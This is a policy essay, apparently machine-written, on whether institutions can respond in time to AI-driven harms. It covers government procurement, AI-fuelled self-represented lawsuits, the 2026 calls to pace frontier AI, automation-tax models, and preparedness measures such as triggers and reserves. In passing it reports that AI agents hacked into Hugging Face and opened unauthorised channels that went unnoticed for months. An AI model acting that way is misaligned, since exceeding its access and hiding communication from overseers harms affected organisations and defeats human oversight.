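Faster ways of buying can leave an agency with less control. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not meet its deadlines with a new contract for planning software, so it used an existing one. Its officials said the existing contract did not let them require the supplier to test the system after the purchase. Agencies also did not systematically record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it was not worth the extra cost. The department did not write down the lessons, although it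 was working on several similar systems.

Faster procurement would not fix the weak incentives to adopt AI that *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, describes in government. Officials take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it works, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers. Vaintrob expects the gap in AI adoption between government and business to widen, partly because firms that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next system.

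The agencies that adopt AI first may also not be the ones that must help people who lose their jobs. Vaintrob reports that the Defense Department accounts for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that adoption accelerated between 2023 and 2025 but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. It cites low public trust in AI as one obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames pay caps, slow hiring, and rules that make new recruits sell their investments.

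Some of these obstacles protect people. A benefit office holds medical and financial records, which it should not pass to a supplier whose security nobody has checked. Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI steadily because an agency that has waited for years may install it in a hurry during a crisis, with less testing and little experience of its own. This is plausible, but starting early does not guarantee care, since Australia began its flawed Robodebt scheme without any such emergency.

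AI would still help if it arrived late. If the hypothetical offices got it after two years and could then process 530,000 claims a month, they would clear the remaining queue of 1.8 million in about eight months instead of three years.

### More work for public bodies

AI can also add to public bodies' work. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because AI-written stories had raised the number to about five times the usual level. Shah and Levy cite this case in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) and point out that courts cannot do the same. American federal courts have to accept the cases people bring, and only Congress can add permanent judges.

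Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without a lawyer accounted for around 11% of these cases. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022.

Each case also produces more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case averaged 23.3 entries on the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. With more cases as well, the total number of entries per court rose by 158%. Cases took about as long to finish as before. The courts seem to have absorbed the extra work so far, though these figures don't measure whether judges gave each case less attention.

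The timing suggests AI contributed, but Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved it. The increase was concentrated in types of case where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and there was almost no increase in patent cases. They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

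Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes this interpretation. It argues that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt could also explain the rise. People in financial trouble end up in consumer cases and cannot afford lawyers. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that no study has shown that people would not have filed these cases without AI. He notes that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last major recession. Georgetown Law puts the rise between 2008 and 2012 at 42%.

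Even the larger figure is well below the recent rise, which took the number of cases 79% above its earlier average. Hardship probably explains part of the increase, but it could explain all of it only if its effect were much larger than after 2008. Georgetown Law also objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing. Shah and Levy's check partly addresses this, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints written before AI tools were common. The detector may still have missed some AI-written complaints, in which case 18% is too low.

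AI may help more people file lawsuits without helping them win. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analysed about 2.8 million filings, classified 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form as probably drafted with AI. These complaints cited more legal authorities than others did and were more likely to come from people suing for the first time. But they won no more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss them.

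Businesses report a similar increase. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by the law firm Fisher Phillips in which employment lawsuits by people without a lawyer rose 49% in 2025. The firm represents employers, so it has an interest in the subject.

Grant agencies have the same problem with applications. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, citing the use of AI to write large numbers of them. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

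Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments even before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using simple software. Officials could group comments that repeated the same text, but AI can word each one differently, which makes a coordinated campaign much harder to detect.

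Institutions can use AI to read all this, but they may not keep up. If courts sped up as much as the Irish central bank's staff did on documents, they could handle about 1.5 times as many entries, but entries from self-represented cases grew to more than 2.5 times their earlier number. These cases are only part of a court's work, so the comparison overstates the problem, but it does show that people outside an institution can gain more from AI than its staff do.

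A limit like the one on grant applications is quick to introduce and does little harm if few honest applicants need more than six. A limit on benefit appeals would be much harder to defend. Some people never appealed before because they could not write the letter, and Georgetown Law rightly objects to treating people who finally reach a court as a burden. If many of the 30,000 monthly appeals in the earlier example succeed, the office has been refusing people who were entitled to money. It could then use AI to find and correct common mistakes in its refusals, so fewer people would have reason to appeal.

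## Would slowing AI development give institutions useful time?

If institutions cannot respond faster, AI developers could slow down instead. Outsiders had proposed this for years, and in 2026 many of the people who build the most capable models began asking for it too.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By that evening, 1,134 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that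 can slow automated model development* (2026).

In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked for the means to slow AI development if it became necessary, but not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that companies might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*.

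In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly behaved agents could already do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more capable agents of that kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

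Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he does not want companies to stop training models.

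Companies would spend that time mainly on alignment, testing and security, which would not directly help the hypothetical benefit office. In the summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that companies may have to pace development to give "society" time to "harden" around new levels of capability.

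### What companies and governments did next

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI as well, but he did not endorse the whole plan. Neither did Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

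Some companies had already paused part of their work. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused most work with tool-using versions of its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press. The companies were dealing with security problems, so these pauses are weak evidence that they would stop to give legislatures or schools time.

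The US government rejected a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". The White House accord that companies signed later that month does not limit the speed of development. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. As thezvi explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes a broad federal override of state rules.

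Progress had not visibly slowed by December. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index two months after Amodei's essay. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this is weaker evidence because the estimate mostly covers the period before the essay.

### A pause or a slower rate

Companies can pause AI development and then resume at the old pace, or they can continue more slowly. In the doubling model, a harm that doubles every four months grows 64-fold during a 24-month response.

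By itself, a one-year pause before the harm begins only delays it. If institutions wait until the harm appears, they still need 24 months to respond, and the harm still grows 64-fold in that time. If they use the year to cut their response time to 12 months, the harm grows eightfold. Slowing the harm's growth helps even if institutions change nothing, because a harm that doubles every eight months instead of every four also grows eightfold during a 24-month response.

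| Policy | Response time | Doubling time | Growth before the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 months | 4 months | 64 times |
| One-year pause, unused | 24 months | 4 months | 64 times |
| One-year pause, used to prepare | 12 months | 4 months | 8 times |
| Half the rate | 24 months | 8 months | 8 times |
| Half the rate, after a well-used pause | 12 months | 8 months | 2.8 times |

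The slower pace has to last until institutions have finished responding. If companies returned to the old pace after a year, the harm would grow about 23-fold.

In the invented country, a two-year pause could prevent the queue if the government began hiring caseworkers on the first day. But the minister would have to ask for the money when there was no queue and the technology expected to cause it appeared to have stopped advancing. Past governments acted faster once a crisis was visible, and during a pause no crisis would be visible. If firms instead spread the same layoffs over five years, no queue would form even if the government did nothing.

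Slowing AI development by a given amount gains more time the earlier it starts. If AI would otherwise reach a critical capability in two years, halving the pace gains two more years. If it would do so in six months, halving the pace gains only six more months, and companies would have to slow to a third of their present pace to gain a year. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore requires either an early start or a drastic slowdown.

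These calculations assume that slowing development also slows the growth in harm. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks but doubtful for job losses, because firms could keep installing existing models throughout a pause.

### Why economists favour gradual adoption

Economists have mostly studied a different policy, a temporary tax that makes firms automate more gradually. One reason for such a tax is that people change jobs slowly. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, modelled the automation of routine American jobs after 1985. To match the wage losses in the data, they had to assume that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, ignoring retirements, half would still be in the affected jobs after about 26 years.

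In their model, a machine can do the same work as a person, so it limits the wage that a worker can ask for. Taxing the machine raises that limit. With a fixed rate of job-changing, the best tax rate on a technology at any moment is

τ = Σ (w/m) × (v − 1) × e

The sum includes all groups of workers, even those who gain. For each group, w is its total wages and m is what firms spend on the technology. The term v is the value to society of an extra dollar for someone in the group, relative to the average, and it is above 1 for people who have lost much of their income. The last term, e, is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when firms use 1% more of the technology. The tax eventually falls to zero because once people have left the automated jobs, higher wages in those jobs help hardly anyone.

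Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the tax should have started at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers could borrow and share risks. If workers could save, the best policy would have delayed this automation by four to five years to give them time to prepare. Without a tax, affected workers lost 1% to 3% in welfare while others gained 8%. The tax would have raised the affected workers' welfare by two to four percentage points and lowered the others' by one or two.

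In the same model, welfare would have been 0.42% lower if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly, even with no tax in place. Slower invention makes every use of a machine more expensive and raises no revenue, whereas a small tax stops only the uses that were barely worthwhile and raises money the government can give to households.

This result counts against slowing AI development to protect jobs. But it comes from a change that took two decades, in a model that leaves out overloaded benefit offices and cyberattacks. Lehr and Restrepo also show that in an economy without such taxes, faster progress can raise or lower welfare. Welfare is more likely to rise when workers change jobs quickly and the technology improves slowly at first, and AGI might meet neither condition.

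The argument so far depends on caring about who gains and who loses. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption. Its result depends on workers being slow to change jobs and limited in how much they can borrow. A claims clerk who expects to earn well again in three years, but has no savings and cannot get a loan, might give up $1.50 then for $1 now. The firm weighs present against future income at the market interest rate, so it does not account for automation cutting her pay when she needs it most. Slowing automation while she changes jobs moves income to the years when it is worth more to her.

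Beraja and Zorzi measure the pace of automation by its half-life, roughly the time in which half of the eventual change happens. Without intervention, the half-life is 16 years. The best policy, a tax on automation, lengthens it to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Welfare rises by 0.80% for workers whose jobs firms automate, but falls by 0.19% for other workers and by 0.08% for new generations. The overall gain is 0.20%. In a 2022 version of the paper, they put the gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit evidently depends heavily on the details of the model.

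Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add the risk of harms that nobody yet knows about. They assume that a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, that society gradually learns whether it will, and that some industries may be unable to abandon it afterwards. In the simplest version, an industry should adopt the technology only if

N − O > pλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

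The left side is the immediate gain: output with the new technology, N, minus output with the old one, O. The right side is the expected loss, where p is the current belief that a disaster will eventually happen, λ is the yearly rate at which one would strike if so, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The brackets contain the lasting loss, which depends on the damage d (as a multiple of the industry's output), the discount rate r and the growth rates g_O and g_N of the two technologies.

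Each year without a disaster lowers p. In the example, p starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the condition implies that no industry should adopt the new technology for about 18 years. About 3% of industries should have adopted it after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 77% after 40. Full adoption takes a little over 40 years.

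If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption in the model because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster. And with growth close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies so far in the future that a short delay loses little of it.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few industries use the technology. But schools learned how ChatGPT affected essays because students used it. If most harms are discovered through use, society would learn more from small trials than from a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people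 learn.

A uniform tax on AI also cannot change which industries adopt it first. A use that threatens the public may be very profitable for a firm and carry little risk to it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk industries adopt AI freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until it has proved fairly safe.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another reason why firms may automate too fast. When a firm replaces workers, those workers spend less and every firm loses some sales, so the firm bears only part of the loss it causes. The paper proposes a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, where ℓ is the total loss of sales from automating that task and N is the number of firms. With ten firms, each already bears a tenth of the loss it causes, so the tax charges it for the other nine-tenths. The government would need to know how much each firm had automated,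 which is hard to observe, though purchasing records might help.

All of these models support slowing the use of AI more clearly than slowing its development. They also assume that a government can introduce the right tax when automation begins. If a legislature needs two years to pass that tax, a few developers could voluntarily slow down much sooner. This would help protect jobs until the tax, which would work better, took effect.

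### What a slowdown would cost

The main drawback of slowing AI development, as Amodei himself describes, is that it would delay medical cures. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay to those cures would result in about three million preventable deaths.

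A one-year slowdown in AI would probably delay cures by less than a year, because trials and factories take time however good the models are, and researchers could keep using existing models. The delay could still do great harm, so a slowdown is worthwhile only if it makes a lasting disaster noticeably less likely. Amodei believes it would, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

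### Rivals and enforcement

A slowdown also poses a prisoner's dilemma. Each company or country does best if only its rival slows down, so both may race even though both would prefer to slow down together. But if each side fears a disaster more than it fears losing, each would slow down if it could be sure that the other had. The main task would then be to check that both had slowed down, which is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

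It would still be hard to check whether companies had slowed down. METR's review of Anthropic showed that evaluators with access to a company may be unable to publish their best evidence. There is also no agreed unit for the speed of progress, so it is difficult to write a limit on it. A release date is much easier to verify, but a developer can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers. Withholding a model from customers also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

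Competition between countries limits how long a slowdown can last. Amodei wants to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing the theft and copying of American models. American companies could then slow down without falling behind, but only for as long as their lead. Alberto thinks China is far behind, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. If the lead is only months, American companies would lose it by spending a year or two on safety, unless China slowed down too.

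The restrictions could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese government has little reason to join a slowdown that it expects will keep China permanently behind. It might be more interested in an offer to relax some restrictions in return for inspections, though Amodei would probably object that this gives up the lead before anyone knows whether the inspections work.

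### Who would control the pace?

Limits on progress would help the companies already ahead, since a newcomer could not catch up by moving faster. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing when Amodei published his essay, and some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. His motives don't determine whether he is right, but they are a reason not to let the leading companies write the limits themselves. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some coordination would need government support.

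Thezvi instead complains that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence while it tries to set a good example, and so encourages others to race too. Amodei argues in defence that good practices spread when companies compete for staff who care about them. Competition for staff could spread cheap precautions quite well, but it seems less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses customers for as long as its rivals keep going.

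Giving the decision to a government creates another danger, because officials who can decide which companies may train models can favour their allies or exempt the army and the security services. If companies slow only their releases, a few executives and officials could use far more capable systems than everyone else for months. A law could reduce these risks by applying the same limits to every developer, including the state, and by expiring unless the legislature renews it. But a law would take time to pass, and supporters of a voluntary slowdown favour it partly because it would not have to wait for legislation.

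### Would institutions use the time?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The EU's experience with its AI Act supports the comparison, since most member states missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce it. If slower AI development gave these states an extra year with no deadline, they might well waste it.

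Safety researchers would be more likely than benefit offices to use the time well, because they already have staff, models to study and experiments they want to run. A benefit office would first have to persuade a finance ministry to pay for caseworkers the office did not yet need. This is a good reason to prefer slower development to a pause, since slower development helps even an office that fails to prepare.

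Governments could also end a slowdown when preparations are complete instead of on a fixed date. OpenAI set itself a similar condition in September, when it said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. If a slowdown lasted until public bodies were ready, AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more caseworkers. But a ministry that disliked the technology could then delay it for years by not hiring them.

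## What preparation would shorten the response?

Governments can shorten their response, even without a slowdown in AI, by doing part of the work before a problem appears. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends *societal adaptation*, which means changing society, rather than the AI models, to reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

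Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving contributed.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into the use of an AI system, the initial harm and its wider impact. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, *defence* stops the use from causing the initial harm, and *remedy* reduces the damage that follows. For example, criminals may use AI to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. Police can deter them with prosecutions (avoidance), companies can filter the emails (defence), and insurers can reimburse the victims (remedy).

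The paper proposes a three-step cycle for choosing between such measures. People identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, and carry out the best ones while measuring whether they work. They then use the results in the next round.

### The benefit queue, a year earlier

Suppose officials in the invented country learn, a year before the layoffs begin, that insurers are testing AI for office work. They first trace how this could lead to a queue for benefits and to unpaid rent. The benefit offices can handle 50,000 extra applications a month, so a queue will form if firms lay off more than 600,000 people in a year.

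In the second step, officials compare responses. A law that made firms spread large layoffs over several years would avoid the queue, but firms would oppose it and the legislature might take a year to pass it. As a defence, the government could train civil servants from other departments as a reserve. If the reserve processed 100,000 applications a month from the first day, the queue after a year would be 1.2 million people instead of 2.4 million. As a remedy, a law could stop landlords from evicting anyone who is waiting for a decision, though landlords would bear some of the loss.

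Suppose the government chooses the reserve and the eviction rule. In the third step, it trains the reserve and runs a drill with old applications. The reserve processes only 60,000 applications a month because many of its members can't log in to the benefit system. The government fixes this and repeats the drill.

The framework is useful for thinking of options, but it doesn't rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues say they are not judging the merits of their examples. The framework also sets no deadline, and they note that measures to reduce smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

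### Recognising a problem sooner

Aviation has a good system for reporting incidents. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. People who promptly report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty, so they have a reason to disclose near misses that nobody else would notice.

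Britain is also tightening its reporting rules. A forthcoming bill would make providers of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree that AI developers should report incidents quickly (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but their summit is not until November 2027. A 24-hour deadline helps only after someone notices the incident, and OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agents had opened unauthorised channels.

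Outside evaluators can notice what a company misses or prefers not to publicise. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Reuters, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the next day, though this was a year after the institute had reported rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the journalist Tom Ough's view that Burnham took the danger seriously only after the letter and a cyberattack on the ministry that pays benefits.

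According to Inc. Russia (2026), the letter also warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Outside evaluators who first see a model at its release therefore start months late. Funding also limits evaluation. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of what the British institute receives (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

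Governments have found it difficult to monitor even the job market. American law requires most firms with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff. In March 2025, New York State began asking on its notice form whether AI or other automation was a reason for the layoff. None of the hundreds of firms that filed notices over the next few months said yes. Such notices also don't cover beginners whom firms never hire. Employment surveys can also be badly wrong. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that its monthly figures had overstated employment that March by 911,000 jobs.

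Benefit claims are a better early signal for the invented country because offices already count them and don't have to establish whether AI caused each layoff.

### Deciding in advance

A *trigger* is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a response when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Stock exchange circuit breakers are triggers. The invented country could pass a law that calls up its reserve of civil servants if applications exceed 350,000 for two months in a row. This would replace the six months officials needed to recognise the queue and the eight they needed to pass a budget.

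Suppose the reserve can start work two months after the government calls it up, whereas recruiting and training new caseworkers takes ten.

| Preparation | Time until help arrives | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 months | 2.4 million |
| Trigger only | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 months | 2.4 million |
| Reserve only | 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 months | 2.4 million |
| Trigger and reserve | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 months | 1.6 million |

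Because the layoffs last a year, a trigger or a reserve alone brings help too late to lower the queue's peak, although the offices would clear the queue sooner. With both, help arrives in time to slow the queue's growth. A government that prepares for only one stage of a response may therefore gain much less than it expects.

Governments can also decide faster by delegating power to a small group. In April 2020 Britain set up a Vaccine Taskforce whose head reported to the prime minister, and by July it had ordered vaccines from several developers before anyone knew which would work. The same government bought protective equipment for hospitals under emergency rules, and gave priority to suppliers whom politicians and officials had recommended. The High Court ruled in 2022 that giving them priority was unlawful. By then the health department had written off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion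 it had spent on the equipment in a year, partly because prices had fallen and some of it was unusable.

One difference was that the Vaccine Taskforce had people who could judge a vaccine developer, while officials buying masks dealt with thousands of unfamiliar offers. Delegation saves time only if the people who receive the power know enough to use it. Burnham's government has set up an AI Taskforce, which it says will learn from the vaccine one. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new taskforce's job is to transform public services and unlock growth, so it is mainly a way to adopt AI faster.

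The government is also breaking up its science and technology department. The Institute for Government, the think tank that published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), has criticised this decision. It considers the department's expertise an improvement on the earlier arrangement and notes that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

Delegating power quickly is safer when the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers wide powers for two years, with a vote in the House of Commons every six months, and most of the temporary powers ended on time. But as the Patriot Act showed, an expiry date is a weak safeguard when a power is used in secret, so ministers should also have to publish how they have used their powers.

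### Delivering help sooner

In four weeks in the spring of 2020, about 1.5 million people, roughly six times as many as a year earlier, applied for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people with low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions moved about 10,000 staff to processing claims and paid more than 90% of new claimants on time. Unlike the American states, the department had one national online system.

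The DWP achieved this partly by relaxing its checks. Overpayments rose from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending to 14.5% the following year. A government that plans for quick payments should therefore also plan to check them later, and decide beforehand how much it will try to recover from people who made honest mistakes.

The DWP faced a different emergency in November 2026, when a cyberattack led it to take services offline. Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, report that Prime Minister Burnham blamed AI tools because of the attack's speed and nature. He said the government had prepared for such an attack and that payments were continuing. This is his own account, given within days of the attack, but a benefit system that can pay people while its other services are offline is prepared in an important way.

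Benefits can also rise automatically with unemployment. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme normally adds 13 weeks of payments when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Under its basic rule, the rate must also be at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. By late 2010, after the financial crisis, unemployment was very high but had stopped rising, so this second condition was about to end the extra weeks in many states while jobs were still scarce. Congress had to let states compare the rate with an earlier year.

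A country preparing for AGI should be especially careful with such a condition, because jobs lost to automation may not come back. The invented country could also link the benefit offices' staffing budget to the number of claims.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

The policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in 2025 that societies use the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She argued that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would eventually fail, because building a model with a given capability gets steadily cheaper. But the first developers are usually ahead for a while, which gives defenders time to prepare.

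The buffer lasts roughly until *open models*, which anyone can download and modify, catch up with the best closed ones, because developers of open models cannot withdraw access or reliably keep safeguards in place. In 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at about four months, and the AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. The gap in ability is also fairly small. ITPro reports that by February the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in under five months. If the doubling time is five months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model can complete tasks only about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as the best open model can.

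Fixing software can take about as long as the buffer lasts. Verizon's 2024 data-breach report found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the available fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. After a year, 8% of the flaws were still open. Software makers also need time to write the fixes, and Google's security researchers normally give them 90 days. On these figures, organisations would take 145 days to fix half of the flaws, even if an AI found them all on the first day. A four-month buffer would have ended about three weeks earlier, while a seven-month buffer would have two months left.

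Delays in installing fixes can be disastrous. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Those trusts had not installed the fix or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

Developers can lengthen the buffer through *staged release*, which means gradually giving more people access to a model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this and suggest giving defenders early access so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, fewer than 1% of which had been fixed when it announced the programme.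 OpenAI's restrictions on the public version of GPT-6 Astra serve the same purpose.

The share of fixes is low partly because Anthropic had only just reported many of the flaws. It still shows that early access makes recognition much faster than implementation. A government would probably use the buffer better by paying people to install fixes in hospitals and town halls than by buying more tools for finding flaws.

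Companies' use of their models before release also affects the buffer. Comparisons of open and closed models normally use release dates, so they leave out the months when a company uses a model privately. Those months would lengthen the buffer if defenders such as hospitals also had access. Otherwise, only the company's staff would have the extra time.

The buffer also gives much less protection against job losses. An insurer does not need an open model, because it can buy access to a closed one on the day of its release. How much warning the benefit office gets then depends on how long the insurer takes to reorganise its work. Staged release would help only if developers also delayed sales to ordinary businesses, which would cost them far more than withholding a tool for finding software flaws.

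### Can anyone measure readiness?

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It divides the measurements into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyberattacks, vulnerability might include how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including how quickly organisations install fixes, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training security staff.

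A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, suggested improvements such as larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity. But it produced no overall score, and without an agreed standard or comparable figures for other countries, nobody could say whether Australia was ready. The prototype also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, so it would not have detected the weakness in the invented benefit offices.

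Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks. In 2019, however, it ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both had more deaths per person than most other rich countries in the first year of Covid-19. The index counted laboratories and plans but evidently did not measure how well governments would use them.

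In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and try it on Microsoft's public documents. They acknowledge the objection that talk of "resilience" makes AI seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people it affects. This objection has some force. After the attack on the DWP, Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account, according to The Week. The advice is reasonable, but it does little for someone whose only income is a DWP benefit.

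The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience as largely untested. Simons and colleagues cite the report's explanation that organisations underinvest in these efforts because the benefits are spread across everyone. For example, a hospital that installs fixes promptly also protects other hospitals but pays the whole cost itself.

Drills would provide better evidence than indexes because they measure response time directly. An auditor could send a benefit office simulated applications at twice its usual volume and record how many it processed within 30 days. A drill may not include the problem that eventually occurs, but an office that fails one has found a weakness before anyone loses money.

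### False alarms, lasting powers and surprises

A trigger can fire when nothing is wrong. The economist Claudia Sahm devised one in 2019 to send people money early in a recession. It fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. It had identified every American recession since 1970, but it also fired in summer 2024, and no recession followed that year. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, not because of mass layoffs.

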